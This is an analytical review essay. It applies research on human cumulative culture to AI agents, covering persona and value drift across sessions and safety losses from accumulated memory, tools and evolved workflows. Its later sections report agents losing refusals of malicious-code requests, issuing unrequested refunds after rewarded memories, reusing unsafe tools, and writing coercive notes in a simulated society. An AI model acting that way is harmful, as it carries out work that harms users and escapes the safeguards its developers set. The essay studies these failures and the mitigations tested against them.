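*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* makes a related distinction between refining tools that use a given set of natural phenomena and learning to exploit new ones. It attributes the unusual diversity of human culture to the second. Most of the evolved scaffolds in earlier experiments look more like refinements, since they made better use of abilities their models already had.

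### Chains of people

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, reproduced the ratchet in a laboratory. Participants folded a paper plane to fly as far as possible or built the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modeling clay. They worked in small groups in which newcomers repeatedly replaced earlier members. Ten chains of ten people built towers. In both tasks, later participants produced better designs than earlier ones, although everyone had the same amount of time. The tasks were fairly easy to copy, however. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* notes that most people have probably folded paper planes before, and that the fold marks show how someone made a plane.

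Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, used less familiar tasks and let participants pass on only text. Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and was told only which keys to use. After each game, the player could edit the previous player's message before passing it on. Players earned a bonus if the next player did well.

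The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Players sometimes failed at the first level of a game that their predecessor had beaten, but they often still passed on much of that predecessor's message, and the next player could use it to master the whole game.

Tessler and colleagues compared these chains with people who played alone and had unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player, in about the same number of lives. Liu's chains of AI agents did worse than a single agent that had its full history.

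The gap doesn't show that people are better at this than language models, because the experiments differed. Liu limited each note to 300 characters, and the games were different. The human players also started from the previous message, so any text they didn't change was copied exactly. Agents that edit a playbook item by item have the same advantage.

### How many people a skill needs

If most people copy a difficult skill badly, a group can lose it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this in 2004. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical copy falls short by α, but attempts vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky one may surpass the original. In a group of N people, average skill changes in each generation by

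Δz̄ = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 4,000 gains about 1.9 units of skill per generation, while a group of 400 loses about 0.4. The larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is better.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools, and when Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit was simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich argued that their isolated population was too small to maintain the more difficult skills. Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the tools suited the islanders' circumstances, so giving some up may not have been a loss. Others have questioned whether larger populations generally have more complex tools. The model shows how a small group could lose a skill, but it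 doesn't establish that the Tasmanians lost theirs that way.

Experimental results also conflict on whether having more people to learn from helps culture accumulate. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that people given tasks such as tying complex knots made much more progress when they could learn from five predecessors than from one. But when 543 students folded paper planes for *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, chains improved most when each student learned from one predecessor rather than two or four. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review, concludes that accumulation is more likely in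 larger groups or in groups whose members are only partly connected. Partial connection may help because subgroups develop different solutions, which people can later combine.

For agents, copying a file exactly reduces α to zero for the text, so even one agent can preserve a complicated procedure. This removes the main reason that Henrich's model requires a large population. More agents could still help find improvements, but ten times as many add only 2.3β per generation, and β is probably smaller for copies of one model than for the same number of people, because the copies tend to try similar things.

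### How fast culture changes

Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human technologies, such as the length of projectile points and the depth of houses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He measured both in darwins:

d = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years.

Rates of change in both technologies and animal traits look faster when measured over shorter periods, because many changes reverse and many traits stop changing after a while. A simple average would therefore be misleading, so Perreault compared rates over the same interval. The two changed by about the same amount over a month, roughly 1 per cent, and were still close over a year. Over 1,000 years, a typical technology changed by 42 per cent and a typical animal trait by 6 per cent.

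These are changes in size, and a longer spear point isn't necessarily a better one. The animals were also not human, so the figures show how quickly culture can change compared with bodies in general. Some technologies barely changed. Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

The measured rate of cultural change depends on the length of the period studied, and the same may be true of drift in agents. In Perreault's data, a technology changed only about 16 times as much in 1,000 years as in one year, on a logarithmic scale. An agent's conduct may likewise change noticeably in its first week and much more slowly over the following year, so multiplying the weekly rate by 52 could greatly overestimate the year's drift. It could also underestimate the drift if the agent's changes build on one another.

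### Cultural attraction

The ratchet requires fairly faithful copying, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people do much of it. On his account, people use what they hear or see as evidence and reconstruct something similar, guided by what they already know and find easy to understand. So a tradition can stay stable even if each person copies it badly, because their reconstructions converge on the same form, called an attractor. In one of his examples, a careless storyteller has the hunters rescue Little Red Riding Hood from the wolf's belly but forgets her grandmother. Listeners who retell the story will probably have the hunters rescue the grandmother too.

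In iterated learning, what is passed on drifts toward the learner's prior, and the same applies to agents that rewrite their notes. Copying an instruction file exactly preserves its wording, but each agent still has to interpret it and may treat an unusual rule as a more familiar one. That error doesn't build up, because the next agent reads the original rule rather than the previous agent's interpretation.

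Mesoudi and Thornton suggest that the ratchet and attraction explain different parts of culture. Stories and artificial languages tend to become easier to learn as people pass them on, whereas science and technology become harder because each advance gives the next generation more to master. If people returned to whatever seemed intuitive in science and technology, they would lose what earlier generations had accumulated.

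### Two artificial societies

The Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA meet the core criteria for cumulative culture, if copying code or a prompt counts as social learning. But people chose the tasks and set the scoring rules, so neither program could create new standards of success, as human culture does. Two experiments from 2026 gave agents more freedom.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 agents on a grid with scarce food. All used the same frozen open model with 32 billion parameters, and each lived for at most 100 time steps. They could send messages, share or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written notes that outlasted them. Offspring inherited a randomly altered version of their parent's personality. To test the effect of the notes, the researchers also ran a version where agents could write notes but not read them.

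When agents could read one another's notes, they built on them. The longest line of descent among the notes averaged 175 steps, whereas lines stayed short when agents couldn't read the notes. Late in one run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub, manifestos for independence in response, and a note threatening to destroy unauthorized collaborations.

This looks like a written tradition, but a language model classified which notes descended from which, and some of those links may reflect only resemblance. More importantly, there is no sign that the notes helped populations survive. Populations lasted 1,671 steps on average when agents could read the notes and 2,251 when they couldn't. The researchers suggest that agents without notes had less to process, but with five runs of each version the difference could be chance. Mesoudi and Thornton's definition of cumulative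 culture requires improved performance, so this is evidence of accumulation but not clear evidence of cumulative culture.

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) had a clearer measure of success. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, and the other had the list of treatments. Each character they sent took a second. When they had only 150 seconds per round and could discuss their performance between rounds, pairs running on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 often invented terse codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. Two weaker open models stayed close to English and failed every round under the same time limit.

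After 14 rounds, the experimenters replaced the agent that treated the alien with a newcomer, who could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers who had read more rounds did better, and some asked what a symbol meant. Results varied a lot between codes. The new pair succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds with one GPT-5.4 code, compared with 85 per cent for the original pair, but in 55 per cent with one Opus code, compared with 94 per cent for the original pair.

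Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that never invented a code, could partly learn the codes that Sonnet had invented, though it still did much worse than the stronger models. This is direct evidence that a frozen model can learn from other agents a behavior that it doesn't develop by itself, so testing a model alone may underestimate what it will do in a population.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative cultural evolution. It is reasonable to claim only the ingredients, because their experiment included just one replacement and so doesn't show that a series of newcomers would keep improving a code.

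### Where frozen weights differ from a genome

The human genome kept changing as culture developed. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but in several populations that kept dairy animals, genetic variants that preserve it into adulthood became common within the last 10,000 years. Biologists call this gene–culture coevolution, because a cultural practice changed which genes were useful. Frozen weights can't adapt to agents' notes in this way unless a developer trains a new model. Culture on a fixed base can therefore do slightly less than human history suggests, though a change in digestion explains little about writing or software.

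A bigger difference is that people learn by changing their brains. A newborn's genome contains no English or arithmetic, and a child acquires both through years of practice. Mesoudi and Thornton note that reading and writing seem to increase intelligence, which may help people accumulate more culture. A language model's weights already contain English, arithmetic and a great deal of written culture, but practice can't change them once they are frozen. The model's design and training procedure are probably a better counterpart of the genome than its weights. An agent with frozen weights is more like an educated adult who can no longer form lasting memories and relies on a notebook.

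Such an adult could live very differently after reading a different notebook, but might never learn the violin from one. Human history therefore suggests that stored text can greatly change what agents do, but it provides much less evidence that text can give them skills their models lack.

Human societies also replace their members gradually, so the old and the young overlap and can correct each other's misunderstandings. An operator can switch every agent to a new model overnight but keep all the notes, so the new model reads notes written by a model with different skills and habits.

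## Drift of persona and values in long-running agents

Stored text can change what an agent knows, how it describes itself and what it treats as important. In some experiments, agents move away from the helpful assistant character their developers trained, while in others they return to it. If models always returned to a default character, stored text could change their conduct only briefly, which would support the freezing argument.

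### Persona, stated values and values shown in action

A persona is the character a model writes as, including its name, its manner and its claims about itself. Stated values are what its text presents as important, for example in a prompt it wrote for itself or in answers to a questionnaire. Values shown in action are the priorities its choices reveal when it must trade one thing for another. A refund agent could call itself Sam, write in its notes that it treats all customers fairly, and still give refunds only to customers who complain loudly.

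Experimenters measure persona by asking the agent who it is, having another model grade its tone, or examining the agent's internal activations as it writes. They measure stated values by counting words or classifying sentences. Fewer experiments measure the values an agent shows in its actions, because doing so requires a task with something at stake, such as deciding whether to approve or block a suspicious payment.

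These measures can give different results. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models still described their assigned persona correctly when asked directly but drifted from it in free conversation, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

### One session or many

Drift caused only by the contents of the context ends with the session. It can return in later sessions, or pass to another agent, only if something stored reproduces it.

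An experimenter can separate the two by opening a new context that contains the stored state but none of the earlier conversation. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this. A program writes an identity into an agent's private files once, then questions the agent in 32 new conversations, each with access to those files but not to the other conversations.

Much of the published evidence concerns single sessions. Leins and colleagues, for example, had four recent models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. Instructions aimed at the behaviors that had drifted reduced it by 87 per cent. No method stopped the drift entirely, but the drift would not have carried over to a new conversation.

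### Persona drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied far longer sessions. Twenty-nine people donated 57 records of real work, most of it programming, with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest contained 2,484 user messages. The experimenters measured drift as follows:

1. They copied the context as it stood at some point in a session.
2. On the copy, they asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy.
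3. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and structure.
4. A judge model scored both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant) without access to the text that came before them.

The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. On one question, the model said it had no preference after the filler (a score of 3) and chose Python after the real session (a score of 0), so the gap was 3. The main results are averages over five questions about coding.

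The experimenters gave one session of 9,643 agent steps to 23 models from 10 organizations, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at 12 points in the session, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted a model's gap. But every model read a session that Claude had produced, so this part of the experiment measured how models respond to another model's transcript, not whether each would drift the same way in its own work.

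Drift usually started early. Some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and then narrowed slightly.

Compaction didn't reliably reset the drift either. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as negligible. Compaction can therefore delete a company's rule but leave the agent's changed manner in place. This may be because the manner depends more on the kind of material in the context than on any particular line. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the original session did, so a summary of coding work may be enough to sustain the effect.

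The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but five judges from different model families disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more on which models drifted more. Countable features such as hedging phrases and answer length also shifted. In an extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

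An anchoring text of about 78 tokens brought the scores close to the maximum on nearly all models. It contains a reminder that the model is an AI assistant, followed by an example of a correctly formatted command. The reminder also states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answers that the judge rewards. On other formatting tasks, a similar text that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. The anchor therefore seems to make models follow instructions more closely in general.

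Naming a favorite language is a change of manner and provides little evidence about values. The drift did cause some practical problems. Four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction, and several other models wrote much longer answers. Tool use didn't get worse. A new session would start without the drift unless the agent had saved text that restored it, but the experiment didn't test this.

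### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's persona in its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction, v, along which higher values mean a more assistant-like state.

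They then followed simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on its previous position, although earlier turns also influenced what the user wrote.

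Distance from the default assistant persona was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Distance isn't harmful in itself, however. The demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both are about equally far from the default.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift while the model runs. If h is the activation at some layer and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replace h as follows:

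h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a position of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position to 5, while a position of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and doesn't change. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method leaves the weights frozen but requires access to the activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

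Coding kept these models close to the default, but coding sessions caused drift in ContextEcho. The two studies' measures probably capture different kinds of drift. Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding itself, while Ding and colleagues asked about preferences and experiences after much longer sessions. Ding and colleagues also tried steering a model along one internal axis, and this didn't recover their behavioral scores.

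### An agent that stopped being Paul

An agent can also lose a persona that its operator gave it. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to write about Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user. This happened after a series of "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompt an agent to check for tasks. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) initially suspected that the repetition had worn the persona away.

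He tested this in 46 trials with the persona kept in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, and none failed. He then found the cause in the code that passed messages to the agent. That code included the persona when a session started but omitted it when the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 to 27,478 characters while the conversation history stayed complete.

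Restoring or omitting that text allowed a controlled comparison:

| When the persona was in the system prompt | What came before the test question | Sessions in which the agent treated Paul as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 31 of 40 |
| First turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 |

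Conversation could sustain the persona for a while without the system prompt, but a single heartbeat was often enough to end it. Additional heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. Fraile Navarro put the persona back for the test question in ten sessions, and all ten recovered.

The change could also go unnoticed. Some agents conversed normally after the user corrected them, but when asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt did so. Fraile Navarro devised this scoring method after the original coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar contrast (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

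Later turns inherited this agent's persona mainly through one block of text. A successor that received the conversation without that block would probably have been Claude, with a record of earlier turns in which it had been Paul. The experiment used one model and one persona, so other combinations may be more stable.

### Attractor states in conversation

When two models talk to each other, each supplies most of the other's context. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the debates started in a common region and then moved toward one typical of that model. The pattern was similar when the debaters had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and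 repeated runs ended in comparable regions.

Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any score above 1 as separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight models in the paper's table scored less.

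When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku shifted its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easily influenced. These debates lasted one session and left no stored state, but an agent that saved notes from such a conversation could pass on the style it had picked up.

The best-known attractor is what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Ko and Geiping report that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. The assistant usually behaves very differently with people.

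### How drift and reversion can both occur

The terms "drift" and "reversion" often describe changes from different starting points. Suppose we score how assistant-like an agent is from 0 to 10, and a model with an empty context scores 8. A long coding session lowers the score to 6, which Ding and colleagues would count as drift. An operator gives another copy a persona that lowers its score to 3. If the persona text then fails to load and the score returns to 8, Fraile Navarro would call that reversion. All three scores come from the same frozen model with different contexts.

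*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents this as v = C(P, E), where v is the values the model expresses, P its weights, E its context and C the reasoning that connects them. The weights determine which responses the model tends toward, and context moves its responses away from them. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' mixture, in which each line of context changes the odds of different kinds of behavior that the model already contains.

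The choice of baseline can also hide a change in values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which only 1.9 per cent of the personas run on GPT-4o showed value drift by a strict criterion. But the population as a whole moved away from its assigned values, toward a greater emphasis on survival. The test compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, so it would miss most of a shift that happened at the start.

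Reversion therefore limits drift only when the text that keeps an agent from returning to its default stops loading. An identity file that loads at the start of every session can prevent that return indefinitely.

### Agents that write their own identity files

Some agents can edit a file that records their personality and values. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes an open-source system with two text files. SOUL.md contains the agent's personality, values, limits and style, and MEMORY.md is a running log of its interactions. To detect drift, the system asks the agent a fixed set of questions and compares a numerical representation of the answers with an earlier one.

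Few 2026 studies track the values in self-written identity files over many sessions, and there is even less evidence on whether moral choices change along with the files. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the longest series of revisions. Six models started with an empty system prompt and repeatedly rewrote it, tried the new version in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that they were finished. With each version they adopted, they left a message for their successor. Across the 54 runs, the models were told to improve themselves, make themselves happier or do whatever they liked.

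The stated values changed very little. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, and persisted even in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions. The wording changed much more, and about 30 per cent of the distinct words in a typical GPT-4o revision were new. This is roughly what iterated learning predicts when one model does all the rewriting and no outside evidence enters the chain. The result is weaker evidence about an agent whose customers reward it for something else, and Stroganov notes that it covers only what the prompts state, not how the models behave.

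When GPT-5.1 had the goal of making itself happier, its prompts accumulated explicit permissions to have positive internal states, which lengthened them from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated desert where they died if they ran out of water. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had a fixed original profile and an editable copy with its values, goals and moral boundaries. After accumulating enough important memories, an agent could compare the two profiles and revise the copy.

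In nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate test, ruthless characters gained a few rules that protected others. They could have been reverting to behavior the model learned in training, but the reflection prompt or the desert story may also have encouraged these rules. Ng and colleagues ran no comparison without personas. Only 8 of the 75 agent histories in that test included any revision, and many agents died before they could make one. The experimenters measured changes in the profiles but didn't establish that conduct changed with them.

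### Stored values and later choices

The evidence that stored values affect choices is better when experimenters write the text. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, put a short statement of values in the instruction file of agents running on Claude Opus 5. Each agent then improved a program over 15 sessions, keeping its code and notes between sessions but not the conversation. One statement favored openness to change, for example by preferring bold transformations to small adjustments, and another favored conservation.

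Across six tasks, agents with the openness statement did better than agents with no values statement, and agents with the conservation statement did worse. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, all ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. The agents also wrote programs that differed in size and approach. A placebo text of similar length made no detectable difference overall, so the effect probably came from the content of the statements.

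In the main experiment, the program restored the original statement before every session, so the experiment could test the influence of values but not their drift. In a variation, agents could revise their own values, and the differences in performance narrowed as scores fell for the best-performing values and rose for the worst-performing ones. This narrowing fits a pull toward the model's own preferences, although Liang and colleagues measured it through task scores rather than moral choices.

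Memories can have similar effects without mentioning values directly. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored signs of traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks where those traits shouldn't matter. With all eight models, the memories led agents to choose worse settings when calling tools. This happened 38 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues refined the 105 scenarios to expose this failure, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

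*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment that examined an identity file and memory together. Tallam replaced the usual cautious self-description of a GPT-4.1 mini agent with a decisive one, let the agent accumulate memories of users who wanted quick and confident answers, and then restored the cautious description. On five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, a judge model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

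Memory evidently carried much of the change, so resetting only the identity file may not undo it. But the experiment had no control agent that kept the cautious self-description throughout while meeting the same users. The users' preferences alone might have made such an agent equally decisive, so the experiment can't show that the decisive self-description had a lasting effect.

### Personas that users copied between chats

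People can also do the copying. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, Adele Lopez described public posts by users whose chatbots had adopted personas with mystical themes. Some of these users pasted text from one chat into another, or into a different company's model, to bring a persona back. Some also shared texts that others could use to start a similar persona.

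If the pasted text caused the likeness, this was horizontal inheritance outside the weights, with human users copying the text. It even passed from one model to another, which inheritance through weights could not do. People's attachment to a persona would also act as selection, because they would be more likely to save and share the texts they liked.

But a collection of posts can't show how common the personas were, because users with unremarkable chats had little reason to post about them. It also can't establish that the texts transmitted anything specific, because similar personas could have arisen separately. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models far from the assistant persona often produced a mystical, theatrical style even without such a text. To test whether the texts had a specific effect, an experimenter could paste them into new chats on several models and compare the results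 with those from other texts of the same length and tone. The word "parasitic" also implies that the personas benefited at their users' expense, but public posts are poor evidence of harm to users and no evidence that a persona had a goal of spreading.

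## Safety losses from accumulated memory and skills

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the freezing argument implies that these refusals should hold whatever an agent has stored. Several experiments have tested this by giving agents harmful or sensitive requests before and after they accumulated memories, tools or skills, while keeping the model fixed. In most of these experiments, the agent became less safe. Most of the agents had learned only from ordinary work, although attackers can also plant harmful content in an agent's memory, as Chen and colleagues describe.

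### Refusals before and after coding practice

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent called SE-Agent work through 50 software problems in three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from 2025. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software, first without this memory and then with it.

After the agent accumulated memory, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor fully complied, for example because its code was incomplete. Over the same period, the share of software problems it solved rose from 46 to 60 per cent, so an operator looking only at that score would have kept the memory.

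However, the two conditions also had different system prompts. The prompt without memory was one sentence describing a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory was much longer and encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Either the length or the encouragement could explain part of the fall in refusals.

### A control for prompt length

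Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the effect of the memory's content from the effect of its length. Their agents did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved what they learned as memory entries. When the agents later faced harmful requests, they retrieved three entries at each step. In the control condition, the experimenters replaced the entries with an equal length of descriptive detail in the system prompt.

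The table gives the share of harmful web requests that each agent carried out:

| Model | Before learning | With learned entries | Same length, no entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Lengthening the prompt made little difference by itself. In the household setting, the learned entries raised the rate of harmful actions by 3 to 9 percentage points, while the longer prompt changed it by no more than about 3 points in either direction. A separate test covered seven models on three benchmarks, with memory kept fixed after the learning phase. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though in some by less than 2 points.

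Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the safety loss to what agents learn from harmless tasks. Records of successful work show how to proceed but contain hardly any examples of when to stop. The agents became less safe when they retrieved more entries at a time, even though each entry was harmless.

But some of the agents had failed at harmful tasks earlier because they got the output format wrong. Their memories corrected the format, and the harmful action then went through. The experimenters examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and attributed 39 per cent of Claude's household cases, but only 9 per cent of its web cases, to corrected formatting. In these cases the agent had become more competent, but its willingness to refuse may not have changed.

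The choice of model still mattered a great deal. Even after learning, Claude carried out fewer harmful web requests than any of the other models had before learning. Frozen weights seem to preserve much of the difference in safety between models, even if they don't keep each model at its original level.

Deployed agents will also receive some harmful requests, and their memories may then include refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that these refusals reduced the loss of safety but also made agents refuse harmless requests more often.

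### What agents learn from satisfied customers

An agent can also become unsafe without anyone making a harmful request. To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and the success rates of the available actions, followed by a new request. The records made a bad shortcut, such as issuing refunds nobody had requested, look good.

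None of the seven models made an unsafe choice without the memories. The counts below come from a run with memories in which another model judged the answers. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

| Area | GPT-5 (of 10) | Claude Sonnet 4 (of 10) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 10) | All seven models (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 7 | 10 | 56 |
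| Service | 8 | 10 | 10 | 63 |
| Medicine | 6 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 9 | 22 |

Models sometimes responded safely despite the influence of their memories. Claude told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services and explained that safety had to override the satisfaction scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a similar case, offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues think that high stakes activate a model's safety training more strongly. This fits Claude's results but not those of GPT-5, which made no unsafe choices in sales and six in medicine.

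The experimenters wrote these memories by hand, so the counts don't measure how often an agent would collect such misleading records by itself. In another test, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B started with an empty memory and served simulated customers for 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This is only one run, but it suggests that an agent can pass a series of safety checks and fail soon afterward because of a single experience.

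### Reused tools and evolved workflows

Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write for themselves, using 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent had a harmless reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second task called for the same tool where security mattered, for example because the archive might contain a file path that leads outside the intended folder, so that unpacking it overwrites a system file. Agents on eight models handled the second task unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

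These percentages aren't a before-and-after comparison. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake. But reuse adds its own risk, because a tool that worked for one task can be inadequate for the next. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients.

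Agents were even worse at judging external tools. The experimenters made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 per cent of the time.

AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving a procedure for writing code with Qwen2.5-72B. The procedure began as a single call to the model and ended as one that generates three answers and picks one. Accuracy on coding problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, but refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

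The new procedure does not mention safety, but its selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. Suppose each of the three answers has an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the procedure returns a refusal only if all three are. The refusal rate would then be 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. Three answers to the same request are probably more alike than this assumes, so something else may also have lowered the rate. Still, most of a model's refusals can disappear from an agent's output even if the model refuses as often as before on each call.

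### How much a warning restores

Shao and colleagues then added short warnings. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they told the model not to pick unsafe or harmful answers.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
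| Agents with remembered successes: unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Evolved workflow: refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each warning recovered roughly a quarter of the safety the agent had lost. The memory warning didn't measurably reduce performance, as the coding agent still solved 60 per cent of its 50 software problems. A warning about outside tools helped far more, raising the refusal rate from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7 to 68.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still failed to refuse almost a third of the malicious projects, and the warning helped Qwen2.5-72B less. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and checking it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they didn't test this.

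### An evolving agent and its twin

The models in these experiments are at least a year old, and most of the tests used openly harmful requests. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for subtler failures, such as sharing too much information or claiming an approval that nobody gave. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 files of linked emails, appointments, bank records and other data.

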